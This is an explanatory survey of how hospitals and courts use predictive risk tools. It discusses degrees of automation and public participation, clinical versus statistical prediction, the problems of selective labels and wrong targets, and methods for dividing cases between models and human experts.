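# Automation and Public Participation in Clinical and Legal Prediction Tools

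## What is a predictive tool, and what do automation and participation mean?

A predictive tool is software that learns from past cases to estimate something unknown about a new case, in order to inform a decision. Hospitals use such tools to estimate which patients will get worse, courts to estimate which defendants will miss a hearing, and insurers and legal services to estimate how a claim will turn out. The software may be a short formula that uses a few facts or a large language model that reads free text. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) treats the whole range together because its subject is how institutions act on people based on predictions. Disputes about these tools tend to mix two questions: how far software should decide cases without a person, and how much say the people affected should have over the software.

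Much decision software makes no predictions. For example, a benefits agency can automate its decisions by coding its existing eligibility rules, written by a committee, into a program. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter from a textbook on fairness in machine learning, distinguishes this practice from two others. One is training a model to copy past human judgments, as essay-grading software copies teachers' marks. The other, which the chapter calls predictive optimization, is training a model to predict an outcome and basing decisions on the prediction. Most risk scores in hospitals and courts are intended as predictive optimization, though they can end up copying past human judgments.

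### Two invented tools, step by step

In two hypothetical examples, a hospital wants its staff to notice sooner when a patient on a general ward is getting worse, and a county court wants fewer defendants to miss their hearings. Each commissions a predictive tool and has to choose a target and a threshold. The target is the measurable thing the model learns to predict, which often stands in for what the institution cares about. The threshold is the score above which the tool recommends or triggers an action. All the figures below are made up.

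| Step | Ward tool | Court tool | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Transfer to intensive care, or death, within 24 hours | Any missed hearing before the case closes | Managers, with the vendor's developers |
| Training data | Three years of vital signs and blood tests | Five years of court files | Developers pick the records; nurses and clerks wrote them |
| Score | 0.12 for one patient this evening | 0.30 for one defendant | Nobody decides; the software calculates |
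| Threshold | 0.10 | 0.25 | A hospital committee; the county's judges |
| Action | A call to the emergency team | A reminder, supervision or jail | A nurse or a judge, unless the software acts alone |
| Appeal | A complaint or a request for a second opinion | A request for a new hearing | A senior doctor; a judge |

Hospital records have no entry for "getting worse", so the developers use an event that has a time stamp, such as a transfer to intensive care. But a transfer happens when a doctor asks for it and a bed is free, so a model that predicts transfers learns about doctors' habits and the supply of beds as well as about illness. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* argues that without an objective record of the outcome, predicting it becomes a disguised way of copying human judgment. The court's target is easier to measure because the file shows whether someone missed a hearing,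 but it is crude because the same entry covers people who fled the state and people whose bus never came.

A further difficulty is that the training data contain the effects of the institution's past decisions. Liu and colleagues write *X* for the recorded facts about a person, *D* for the institution's decision, and *Y* for the outcome. A patient whom an alert nurse rescued looks, in the data, like someone who was never in danger. A defendant whom a judge kept in jail had no chance to skip court. A model that predicts *Y* from *X* alone averages over whatever staff were doing when the records were made, so its estimates can be wrong once staff change what they do. If the county starts texting defendants reminders of their court dates next year, a model trained on earlier years will overstate the risk that they miss court. Koepke and Robinson, whom Liu and colleagues cite, named such estimates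 "zombie predictions".

The score is the model's estimate of the chance that *Y* happens to someone with the recorded facts *x*. If the model is right on average, a score of 0.12 means about 12 in 100 patients with records like these would go on to intensive care or die within a day. The score doesn't account for unrecorded facts about the patient.

The tool flags the patient if the score exceeds the threshold, *t*. The hospital might set *t* so that the tool flags eight patients a night, the number its emergency team can visit. Or it might use a simple formula that weighs the harm of a missed case against the harm of a false alarm. Either way, somebody has to supply a number that the model does not contain, and institutions do not always know who did. A table that converts scores from the Public Safety Assessment, a US pretrial risk tool, into recommendations circulates widely among courts,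 but Liu and colleagues remark that it is unclear how its thresholds were chosen.

A high score also doesn't imply any particular action. Liu and colleagues observe that courts use the same prediction of a missed hearing to recommend both detention and supervised release, which can mean an ankle monitor in one place and a counsellor in another. The people at greatest risk also may not be the people whom the action would help most. Let *Y*(0) be the outcome without a reminder and *Y*(1) the outcome with one. Ranking by risk uses the expected value of *Y*(0), while ranking by benefit uses the expected difference between *Y*(0) and *Y*(1). Suppose a reminder would reduce one defendant's chance of missing court from 40% to 38%, and another's from 25% to 10%. If the county can send only one reminder, ranking by risk gives it to the first defendant, for a reduction of two percentage points, even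 though the second defendant's risk would have fallen by fifteen. Liu and colleagues accept that an institution may have good reasons to put the riskiest or neediest people first anyway, but they want it to make that choice openly.

Before the action, the person concerned need not have done or known anything. Liu and colleagues write that institutional staff can act on a tool's recommendations, while the subjects of the decision "can only respond, appeal, or contest". The value of these options depends on contestability, a person's practical ability to learn the grounds of a decision, dispute it and have it changed. Contestability differs a good deal between our two tools. The defendant stands before a judge and may have a lawyer who asks about the score, whereas the patient whom the ward tool failed to flag will probably never learn that there was a score.

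### Degrees of automation

Automation means letting the tool's output settle a case without a person deciding it. An institution can automate its decisions partly or fully.

Under decision support, the tool gives its output to a person who makes the decision. The ward tool displays a score beside each name, and a nurse decides whether to call anyone. Under an overridable default, the tool acts unless a person stops it. The ward tool calls the emergency team unless the nurse cancels within five minutes. Under deferral, a rule sends some cases to a person and the tool decides the rest. The court could let software release everyone who scores below 0.05 and send everyone else to a judge. Under full automation, no person decides any individual case, although people may still examine the results afterwards.

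The American Medical Association (AMA) publishes a related scale in its *CPT Appendix S*, which guides the wording of US codes for medical services and which an editorial panel revised in May 2026. The AMA uses "autonomous" in a broader sense than the everyday one. At autonomous Level I, the software recommends a diagnosis or treatment and a clinician must accept or reject it, which is decision support in the terms above. At Level II, the clinician has a reasonable opportunity to stop an action before it begins. At Level III, the software starts the action, which continues unless a clinician steps in. The AMA still expects physicians to review the software's performance at this level, typically over many interventions. This review is a form of human oversight, meaning a person's power and duty to check, correct or stop the tool, but it applies more to the run of cases than to any one patient.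 The scale does not cover deferral, because it classifies software by its output and does not separate the patients into groups.

Under UK data protection law, a decision is automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision" (*Automated decision-making*, section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025). *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, from the Information Commissioner's Office, the country's data protection regulator, reserves the term "automated decision-making" for such decisions when they also have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. It is hard to say what counts as "meaningful". A clerk who clicks "accept" on two hundred recommendations an hour takes part in the procedure but decides very little. When a decision is reconsidered, the parallel rules for law enforcement, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), require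 anyone judging whether a human was meaningfully involved to consider how far the new conclusion also came from profiling, the automated assessment of personal traits. The same rules allow a minister to specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful involvement.

A single label for a whole tool can hide differences in how far each of its functions is automated. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) asked which functions of a system to automate and to what extent. They stressed that automation changes human activity as well as replacing some of it. The ward tool fully automates the estimate of risk, even where a nurse makes every decision. It may also change the nurse's work from walking the ward looking for signs of trouble to working down a list.

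### Degrees of participation

Participation is an arrangement through which affected people or the public can influence whether an institution builds a tool and how it designs or oversees it. Affected people are the patients and defendants the tool makes decisions about. Nurses, doctors and judges are professional users. The general public pays for the hospital and is exposed to the consequences of the court's decisions. One person can belong to all of these groups at different times, but the groups may want a tool's threshold set differently. For example, nurses who answer false alarms all night have a reason to raise it, while a frightened patient may want it lower.

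Writers do not always distinguish the people a tool affects from the staff who use it. In *Voices in the Loop*, Mushkani (2026) counts an AI project as participatory if public documents show some way for outsiders to shape decisions about the system. These outsiders can be people the system affects, representatives of their communities, or staff who work with it. A ward tool that nurses helped design but no patient saw could meet this definition, though it would not count as participation in the narrower sense used here. The definition usefully excludes user testing that has no influence on decisions. It also excludes software that only helps people hold consultations, unless participants shape or govern that software too.

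The best-known scale of participation comes from American city planning. In the late 1960s federal programmes for poor neighbourhoods promised residents a part in the plans, and officials meant very different things by it. Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, argued that participation means citizen power, and she ranked arrangements on eight rungs by how much power citizens had over the result. The court tool can stand in for her housing projects:

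- Manipulation and therapy are the bottom rungs, which Arnstein called non-participation. The county puts two former defendants on a board so that it can print their names, or it offers defendants a class on punctuality when they complain about the court's opening hours.
- Informing, consultation and placation are forms of tokenism. The county sends out a leaflet about the tool, runs a survey, or gives defendants committee seats from which they may advise while the judges keep the right to decide.
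- Partnership, delegated power and citizen control are degrees of real power. Defendants' representatives negotiate the threshold with the judges, hold most of the votes on it, or run the pretrial service themselves.

Arnstein's examples show how fine the distinctions between rungs can be. In Philadelphia, a residents' organization won five of eleven seats on the planning committee, money to hire its own staff, and a right to review plans before they went to the city council. She called this partnership. In New Haven, a neighbourhood corporation held eleven of twenty-one seats and prepared the plan itself, which she called delegated power. She also conceded that there might be 150 rungs in the real world, and that neither "citizens" nor "powerholders" form a single bloc.

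In *Varieties of Participation in Complex Governance*, Fung (2006) argues that Arnstein's ladder is still a useful corrective to naive enthusiasm but is defective as an analytical tool. He objects that the ladder treats more public influence as always better, when in some settings a consultative role suits the public better than full control. He proposes replacing the single scale with three questions.

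Fung classifies participation by who takes part, how they communicate and decide, and how much authority they have. Participants range from expert administrators and elected politicians, through paid lobbyists and unpaid lay representatives, to people chosen by lot, those who attend open meetings, and the public at large. They may only listen, or they may voice preferences or form new ones through discussion. If the group must reach a decision, it can bargain, deliberate towards agreement, or leave the matter to technical experts. Participants may only educate themselves, or they may sway public opinion, advise officials, govern jointly with them, or make the decisions themselves.

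The county could involve the public in decisions about the court tool through an open hearing or a panel. Anyone may come to the hearing, where most people listen, a few speak, and the judges promise to take note. The panel consists of twelve former defendants, drawn by lot, who meet over three weekends, hear from the developers and set the threshold. The two arrangements differ on all of Fung's questions, while Arnstein's ladder directly measures only the difference in authority. Who takes part matters especially for a tool like this. Fung notes that open meetings attract wealthier and better-educated people, so few defendants may turn up. Drawing lots among all residents would correct for income and education, but would probably still seat hardly anyone with a pending case. The county first has to decide whether it wants to hear from affected people or from the general public.

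### Deciding a case and setting the rule

Automation is the extent to which a tool, rather than a person, decides each case, and participation is how much say affected people have over the rule for all cases. Any degree of one can occur with any degree of the other. A panel of former patients could choose the ward tool's target and threshold, and the tool could then call the emergency team without involving a nurse. Or a judge could decide every release in person, using a score that no defendant helped design.

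Appeals are hard to classify as participation. Mushkani lists complaint and appeal channels among the mechanisms of participation, but a defendant who wins an appeal changes only one result, and the tool still applies the same threshold to the next person. An appeal becomes participation in the rule only if someone collects the outcomes of appeals and has to reconsider the tool's design in light of them.

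The questions are separate, but the answer to one can bear on the other. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* points out that automation requires an institution to fix in advance every criterion it will consider. It describes a state that used software to decide who was eligible for a caregiver. The form asked about foot problems, and an assessor recorded none for an amputee. A person deciding that case could have seen at once that the answer defeated the purpose of the question, but the software could use only the recorded answer.

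Full automation also moves value judgments from the many people who decided cases to the few who design the tool, and from the moment of decision to months or years before it. A judge who thinks jail is too harsh a response to a missed bus can act on that view in the case before her. If software decides the case, that view counts only if somebody has already built it into the target, the threshold or a list of exceptions. In predictive optimization, as the chapter notes, an institution must express its several goals through the choice of target, and much of the argument that used to be about criteria and weights becomes an argument about that choice. Defendants lose the chance to plead with a judge, which can strengthen their claim to take part in the design, where these judgments are now made.

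How much automation strengthens the claim to participation depends on what the tool does and how much discretion people had before. Automating a text reminder shifts very little discretion. Decision support already shifts some, because the threshold affects which patients come to the nurse's attention. Shifting discretion to a tool can also make participation easier. The chapter quotes Abebe, Barocas, Kleinberg and colleagues on the explicit choices that computing requires, and adds that this requirement may be good if it forces value judgments into the open. A panel of defendants could dispute a written threshold of 0.25, but could not examine the unspoken ideas of acceptable risk that forty judges may each have.

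## When does a model predict better than a person?

Psychologists gathered the first large body of evidence on this question. Paul Meehl, a clinical psychologist at the University of Minnesota, reviewed it in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He compared two ways of forecasting from facts about a person. In clinical prediction, a trained person studies the file, perhaps conducts an interview, and forms an overall judgment. In statistical prediction, a clerk or machine puts the facts into a formula built from past cases.

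### What the comparisons found

In one of Meehl's examples, from the 1920s, the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 1,000 men who had come before the Illinois parole board. He listed 21 factors, such as the type of offence and the man's age, and counted how many were in each man's favour. Two prison psychiatrists made their own predictions. *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes the results from Meehl's book. When the psychiatrists predicted success, they were right 85% and 80% of the time, slightly better than the count at 76%. When they predicted failure, they were right only 30% and 51% of the time, against 69% for the count.

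*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) gives the count's figures as 86% and 51%, using a cut-off of ten favourable factors. The two accounts probably use different cut-offs. If so, the choice of cut-off determines whether the formula looks better at spotting successes or failures. The psychiatrists also had an advantage because they could call a man doubtful, and Burgess did not report how often they did so.

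In other studies the formula used much less information than the experts had. At the University of Minnesota, a clerk predicted the first-term grades of 162 students from two numbers, their rank at school and an aptitude score. Counsellors, most of them with doctorates, had those numbers plus further tests, a personal questionnaire and an interview, but their predictions were not significantly better. Another study asked skilled readers of case files to rate specific features of a client's first interview. A crude formula that combined their ratings predicted the client's later progress fairly well, even in a new sample. But when the same readers predicted progress directly, they did no better than chance, because they could not combine the relevant facts they had observed.

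Meehl counted between 16 and 20 usable studies, and in all but one the formula did about as well as the clinicians or better. He was cautious about drawing conclusions because nearly all the studies were about predicting reoffending, recovery from psychosis or success in training, and he thought too little was known about how skilled the clinicians were.

In 2000, Grove, Zald and colleagues pooled 136 comparisons from health and human behaviour in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. By Recht's summary, the formula was clearly ahead in 46% of the comparisons, the two were within about five percentage points of each other in 48%, and the clinicians were clearly ahead in under 6%. He also reports a 2006 review by Ægisdóttir and colleagues of 48 predictions, in which 52% favoured the formula, 38% were roughly level and 10% favoured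 the clinician. Formulas were seldom less accurate than clinicians, but they were roughly level almost as often as they were ahead. Even when the two are level, the formula may be worth using if it costs less than an hour of a psychologist's time.

### Meehl's conditions

On Recht's reading, Meehl favored formulas over clinicians only for questions with a short list of possible answers, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend if released. The clinician and the formula must also have the same data in machine-readable form, the future must resemble the past, and the predictions must be judged on average over many cases. Meehl considered clinical expertise indispensable for open-ended questions. A clinician might also be needed to record the data, for instance by noting a patient's expression.

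Recht argues that once everyone accepts these terms, the formula wins almost by definition. Let *y* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and let *S*(*p*, *y*) be the penalty for predicting *p* when the outcome is *y*. Put everyone with the same recorded facts *x* into one group, and call the share of that group who experience the event *q*. The average penalty for the group is then

*q* × *S*(*p*, 1) + (1 − *q*) × *S*(*p*, 0).

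The prediction *p* that minimises the expected penalty depends only on how the penalty is calculated and on *q*, the probability of the outcome. If the penalty is the squared error, (*p* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 if it doesn't, the best prediction is *p* = *q*. Past rates are the obvious way to estimate *q*, so it is hard to predict better than a table of past rates.

If 30 of 100 defendants with identical records will miss a hearing, a formula that predicts everyone will appear is right 70 times. A judge who knows that about 30 will miss court, but has no further information, might try to pick them out. She will correctly pick about 9 of the 30 and correctly leave out about 49 of the other 70, so she is right about 58 times. She makes about 12 fewer correct predictions than the formula because she tries to distinguish between defendants without any information that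 sets them apart.

A person making a prediction often has information that the table lacks. Meehl imagined a professor who goes to the movies on 90% of Fridays but has a broken leg this Friday. Anyone who knows about the leg will make a better prediction than the table. Meehl accepted this, but wanted to count how often people are right when they claim that a case is exceptional. If their exceptions turn out to be less accurate than the table's predictions, he thought we should ignore those exceptions. Recht uses the term "metrical determinism" for the general point that the choice of measure determines which procedure is best.

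This argument is correct but explains less than it may seem to. It uses the true value of *q*, which nobody knows until the outcomes are in, and a real formula must estimate *q* from old records. It also doesn't explain why the Minnesota counsellors failed to benefit from having more facts than the clerk, which was a discovery about people. Recht also lists ways formulas fail in practice, including missing data and changes in the population. He notes that medical risk scores may stay the same for decades even though they become ineffective within years. His deeper objection is to the scoring, because a doctor or judge may consider benefits to the person in front of her that no average measures.

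Newer models can answer some of the open-ended questions that Meehl set apart. A language model can read a doctor's free-text notes and propose a diagnosis without choosing from a fixed list. In the 2025 version of *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, Brodeur and colleagues tested a model from OpenAI's o1 series, now several generations old, on the records of real patients from a Boston emergency department. At triage, when the records contained the least information, the model gave the right diagnosis or a very close one in about two thirds of cases. Two experienced physicians who read the same records did so in roughly half. This is a better test than exam questions, but the patients came from a single hospital and the physicians worked from text without examining anyone. The task was also to identify an illness that the patient already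 had, which is easier to check than a forecast.

### The bail study and its missing outcomes

Bail decisions fit Meehl's conditions well, because judges make them in large numbers and the outcome is simple to record. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) used the records of about 750,000 New York City defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013. They trained a model that combines many small decision trees to predict who would fail to appear in court from the charge, the criminal record and the defendant's age. They simulated releasing defendants in order of predicted risk, and found that the city could reduce failures to appear by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in failures to appear.

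These estimates face a problem called selective labels. The records show whether a defendant missed court only if a judge released him. Suppose two men have identical files, but one has his family in the courtroom and the other tells the judge he is leaving town. The judge releases the first, who appears for his court date, and jails the second. The model learns from the first man that people with this file are safe to release, so it would release the second as well. Because the second man was jailed, the data contain no outcome for him that could correct the model.

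Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with part of the problem by using the fact that some judges are more lenient than others and that cases are assigned to judges almost at random. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. The outcomes of the lenient judge's 90 are all on record. If the model picks the ten riskiest of them to jail, the remaining 80 can be compared with the strict judge's 80 on how many failed to appear. This comparison doesn't require guessing what the people jailed by the lenient judge would have done. In the study, the model chose the additional people to jail better than the stricter judges did.

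This method can test whether the model would choose well among people whom lenient judges released, but not whether it would be safe to release people whom even those judges jailed. The headline figures require such releases, so the researchers had to estimate these people's outcomes from those of released defendants with similar records. The man who was leaving town shows how such estimates could be wrong.

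The judges' aims are also uncertain. New York law required them to consider the risk of flight, but they may also have worried about violence or about a defendant's children. A model that predicts missed hearings better than a judge does may therefore not be better at the judge's whole task. Kleinberg and colleagues checked several other possible aims and found that the model could also reduce violent crime and racial disparities in jailing, but they could not check aims that the records don't reflect.

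The result also predates New York's 2019 change to its bail law, so the defendants who now face a decision about jail are a different group. The simulation assumes that judges follow the model's ranking, but judges who see a score don't have to.

### How a good score can mislead

A model can do well on its test and still lead an institution to treat people badly, sometimes because it predicts the wrong thing. ImpactPro, a tool from the US health company Optum, helped to choose patients for a programme of extra care meant for people with the greatest health needs, but it predicted healthcare costs. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) cites the study by Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) that exposed this mismatch. People with poor access to doctors cost less than equally ill people with good access, so the tool ranked them as less needy. Obermeyer and colleagues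 calculated that removing the resulting disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Testing how well the model predicted costs would not have revealed the disparity, because it predicted costs well. The researchers later worked with the manufacturer on a target that combined costs with measures of health, which reduced the disparity by 84%. A wrong target can therefore be fairly easy to replace, but only after someone compares it with what the institution wanted.

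A model can also fail at a new site. In 2017 Epic, which supplies patient-record software to many US hospitals, released a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The company claimed an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUC, or area under the curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested the tool on patients at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUC of 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the tool missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis, yet it raised an alert in 18% of all hospital stays.

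In *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences*, Scantamburlo, Charlesworth and Cristianini (2018) explain that a company's own test guarantees little because error rates carry over only if the new cases come from the same distribution as the test cases. A home pregnancy test checked only on teenagers may do worse with middle-aged women, even though the chemistry is the same. Wang and colleagues write that Epic stopped selling the one-size-fits-all version of its sepsis model after the Michigan study and a series of news reports. Kamran and colleagues (2024) then found that the original model did little better than chance when they counted only the scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. Much of its apparent predictive ability seems to have come from signs that the staff already suspected sepsis.

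The question is hardest to answer when a prediction changes the outcome it predicts. In *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, Zezulka and Genin discuss a model built from Pittsburgh hospital data to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The model rated patients with asthma as lower risk. This was accurate because hospitals had been sending those patients straight to intensive care, where they did well. If doctors had used the score to decide whom to admit, they would have sent patients with asthma home, and some would have died. The usual test, on old records held back when the model was built, could not reveal this danger because the patients with asthma in those records had also received intensive care.

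In that example, patients' deaths would at least have revealed the mistake. Zezulka and Genin consider it worse when acting on a prediction makes it look correct. Suppose an employment office predicts that a worker will stay unemployed and therefore gives her place on a training course to someone with better prospects. She stays unemployed, and the office counts this as a correct prediction. In Swiss data, the workers at highest risk of staying unemployed had been less likely to get places on the most effective courses, although they stood to gain the most. Zezulka and Genin propose predicting the outcome under each available decision, such as the defendant's chances with and without a reminder, which requires experiments or strong assumptions.

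### Seven critiques, for forecasts and for diagnoses

Wang and colleagues use failures like these to make a general case against predictive optimization, their term for decisions based on machine-learning predictions of an individual's future. They reviewed 387 articles, reports and web pages, found 47 possible examples, and studied eight in detail, including COMPAS, a commercial risk score that US courts use. They conclude that such tools are illegitimate unless their developers show otherwise, and list questions for developers to answer.

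Their definition leaves out tools that identify a present condition, such as a fracture on an X-ray. The table shows whether each of the seven critiques also applies to those tools. The right-hand column extends their argument.

| Critique | Forecasting a person's future | Diagnosing a present condition |
|---|---|---|
| Good predictions may not lead to good decisions | Higher bail, set because of predicted reoffending, can make reoffending more likely | Weaker, since a standard treatment often follows; but some tumours would never have caused harm |
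| The target differs from the goal | Arrests stand in for crimes | Applies if the label is another doctor's opinion, less if it is a biopsy |
| Training data differ from the cases in use | In some places violent reoffending is under a tenth as common as in the Public Safety Assessment's data | Applies to a new scanner or a new group of patients |
| Social outcomes are hard to predict | A missed hearing may depend on a bus that has not yet broken down | Mostly absent: the fracture is already there, though the image may not show it |
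| Performance differs between groups | Applies | Applies |
| Proper appeals cost time and money | A jailed defendant cannot prove that he would have appeared | Weaker, because a second test can often settle the matter |
| People adapt to the measure | Defendants can guess the best answers to COMPAS's questions about their attitudes | Rare, though a patient who wants a sick note may exaggerate |

The critique about unequal performance applies to both clinical and legal tools because part of the problem is arithmetic. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people, and 200 in the first and 400 in the second have the condition or will miss court. A tool catches 60% of these cases in each group, and half of the people it flags are true cases. In the first group it flags 240 people, of whom 120 are false alarms, which is 15% of the 800 people who should not have been flagged. In the second group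 it flags 480, and the 240 false alarms are 40% of the 600 who should not have been flagged. The tool performs equally well in both groups by two reasonable standards, the share of cases it catches and the share of its flags that are correct, but its false alarm rate is much higher in the second group. Retraining cannot make all three measures equal unless the tool becomes perfect or the groups' underlying rates converge, so someone has to decide which inequality matters most.

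The critique about the limits of prediction separates the two kinds of tool most clearly. A better scanner or a larger model may find fractures that today's tools miss, because the evidence exists, but more computing power will not supply facts about next month that nobody has recorded or that depend on events that have not happened yet. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Dressel and Farid in which COMPAS, with access to 137 facts about each defendant, was no more accurate than people with little or no criminal justice expertise. A simple formula using two facts did about as well.

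Diagnosis and forecasting sometimes overlap. The sepsis tool predicts an illness that may already have begun. A developer can also label old scans by whether the patient later became ill, which avoids copying the mistakes of the doctors who first read them but turns the diagnosis into a forecast. The evidence behind the seven critiques is uneven. Wang and colleagues found concrete evidence of six of the seven flaws for COMPAS, but only partial or circumstantial evidence of all seven for Velogica, a life-insurance tool. They attribute such gaps largely to companies that publish little and to a shortage of research. That explanation is plausible, but the case against the less-studied tools is still partly an inference from the others.

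Defenders of these tools can reply that human decisions have many of the same flaws. A flaw that affects a judge and a model equally gives no reason to prefer the judge. A judge never learns whether the people she jailed would have come to court, so selective labels distort her experience too. She can't foresee that a defendant's bus will break down. She may judge one group more harshly than another, and a defendant may tell her what she wants to hear. Wang and colleagues themselves describe human judgment as noisy, costly, biased and arbitrary.

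Some criticisms of prediction tools apply less to people. Human decision-makers can argue about what is fair while they decide cases, whereas a tool applies one conception of fairness everywhere until somebody changes it. If a tool is built to predict the wrong outcome, the mistake can affect every court that buys it, while forty judges are unlikely to all make the same mistake. The limits of prediction, however, apply to both people and tools. If neither a judge nor a model can predict with much accuracy who will miss a hearing, then replacing the judge with the model matters less than how much depends on the prediction. A county can, for example, send every defendant a reminder without predicting who will miss a hearing.

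## How can cases be divided between a model and a person?

Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) argue in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* that an institution can decide case by case whether to use a model or a person. Comparing their average accuracy doesn't settle how much to automate, because a model that beats doctors on average may still do worse on some patients, and one that is less accurate overall may still do better on a large group of easy cases. Raghu and colleagues want software to produce a prediction for each case and an estimate of how well that prediction compares with the one a person would make.

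### The eye-image experiment

The researchers tried this on photographs of the back of the eye, which doctors use to check for diabetic retinopathy, a potentially blinding condition caused by high blood sugar. They trained a neural network on doctors' grades to decide which patients needed to see a specialist. Several doctors had graded each test image independently, and doctors had then discussed it to settle on an answer. This let the researchers estimate how likely the doctors and the network each were to get a particular image wrong.

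Dividing the images between doctors and the network brought the error rate down to roughly 3.5%, compared with 4% for full automation and roughly 5.5% for doctors alone. The network made fewer errors on average, but doctors were less likely to be wrong on about 5% of the images. The gain also came partly from freeing doctors' time. If a clinic has enough doctor time for one reading per image and the network takes half the images, doctors can read each of the others twice.

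To decide which images should go to doctors and which to the diagnostic network, the researchers trained two more networks, one to predict where doctors would disagree and one to predict where the diagnostic network would be wrong. For comparison, they also sorted the images using the correct answers, which no clinic would have. Both methods beat giving all the images to doctors or all to the network, but sorting with the correct answers worked much better. Raghu and colleagues attribute the 3.5% to "optimal triage" but don't specify the method in their summary of the result. It is therefore safer to treat the figure as what good sorting could achieve than as what a clinic should expect.

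They also found that the network made no errors on one group of images, which made up 44% of the total. A hospital that considers a machine's error far worse than a doctor's could still reasonably automate that group. However, the researchers set the group's boundary where errors began in the test images, and finding no errors in a sample doesn't prove that the true error rate is zero. After 1,000 cases without an error, a true rate of three in 1,000 would still be plausible.

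### When to pass a case on

Let *M*(*x*) be the model's expected error cost on case *x*, meaning the chance of an error multiplied by the harm it would do. Let *P*(*x*) be the same for the person, and *c* the cost of a review. The institution should pass the case to the person if

*M*(*x*) > *P*(*x*) + *c*.

If there are too few staff to review every such case, they should first review those where *M*(*x*) − *P*(*x*) is largest. In the invented example below, every error does the same harm.

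| Cases | Number | Model's errors | People's errors | Errors avoided per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 700 | 7 (1%) | 21 (3%) | −0.02 |
| Middling | 200 | 16 (8%) | 12 (6%) | 0.02 |
| Hard | 100 | 30 (30%) | 10 (10%) | 0.20 |
| All | 1,000 | 53 | 43 | 0.01 |

Giving the model only the easy cases reduces total errors to 7 + 12 + 10 = 29, even though people make fewer errors than the model overall (43 against 53). If staff have time to review only 100 cases and choose the hard ones, the total is 7 + 16 + 10 = 33. Reviewing 100 cases picked at random would leave about 52 errors, barely fewer than the model makes alone.

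Now suppose each review counts as 0.05 errors. Reviewing a hard case avoids 0.20 errors, so it is worthwhile, but reviewing a middling case avoids only 0.02 and isn't. The total for errors and reviews together is equivalent to 38 errors if a person reviews only the hard cases, and 44 if the person reviews the middling ones as well.

### Learning to defer

The software has to learn which cases to pass to an expert, because they don't come labelled by difficulty. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) explains why it can be better to train the model and the deferral rule together than to train the model alone and then compare its accuracy with a separate estimate of how often the expert is right on each kind of case. Suppose a simple model can't fit two groups of patients at once, and the expert is always right about the larger group. If the model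 is trained alone, it compromises between the groups and may do badly on both, but if it is trained with the deferral rule, it can leave the larger group to the expert and fit the smaller one well.

Their method treats "ask the expert" as one more answer that the model can give. If there are five possible diagnoses, the network assigns probabilities to six options. For each past case, the training data must contain the record, the correct answer *y*, and the expert's answer. The training penalty for a case is

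−log *p*(*y*) − *e* × log *p*(defer),

where *e* is 1 if the expert was right and 0 if not. When the expert was wrong, only a higher probability on the correct answer lowers the penalty. When the expert was right, a higher probability on deferring lowers it too. Mozannar and Sontag prove that the best possible solution to this training problem defers exactly when the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right. That is the rule above with equal error costs and free reviews, apart from ties, and they note that a cost for asking the expert is easy to add.

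Joint training helped most when data were scarce. In a test on small photographs of animals and vehicles, with a simulated expert and 2,000 training images, the combined system was right 70% of the time, compared with 62% when the researchers trained the parts separately. With the full training set, the advantage averaged about one percentage point. Nearly all the experts in the paper were simulated, including those for chest X-rays, so the results are evidence about the training method but not about how well it would work with doctors.

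Another of their experiments shows that adding a fair reviewer can make a system less fair. A classifier for hate speech and offensive language wrongly flagged harmless tweets in African-American English 23 percentage points more often than other harmless tweets. For a simulated expert, the gap was only 3 points. When the researchers divided the tweets between the two by comparing the classifier's confidence with the expert's, the gap for the whole system was 45 points. Their own method did not do significantly better.

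Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 30% of harmless posts from one group and 10% from another, while the expert wrongly flags 3% from each. If the deferral rule sends the expert nearly all the doubtful posts from the second group but few from the first, the second group's rate falls towards 3% while the first group's stays near 30%. Both groups may be better off, but the gap between them has grown from 20 points to about 27. An institution therefore has to check the combined system for unequal treatment, even if it has already checked the model and the staff.

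### CoDoC

A hospital that buys a diagnostic model usually can't retrain it. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022), a version of which was published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023, describes CoDoC, a system designed for this situation. CoDoC uses only the diagnostic model's confidence score. It is given past cases with the score, the clinicians' reading and the true result, such as a biopsy. It estimates whether the model or the clinicians are more likely to be right at each score, and defers to the clinicians where they are. Because cancers are rare in screening, few cases are available at any one score, so the estimates also draw on cases with similar scores.

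The largest breast-screening test used mammograms from 25,856 women in England, 414 of whom had a confirmed cancer within 39 months. Two readers interpret each mammogram there, with a third opinion if needed. When CoDoC sent only the cases it deferred through this whole process, the average number of readings per case fell from 2.1 to 0.7. The system caught about the same share of cancers, and it correctly cleared 96.9% of women without cancer, up from 96.1%. The abstract reports 25% fewer false positives, but the rounded percentages imply a reduction of about a fifth.

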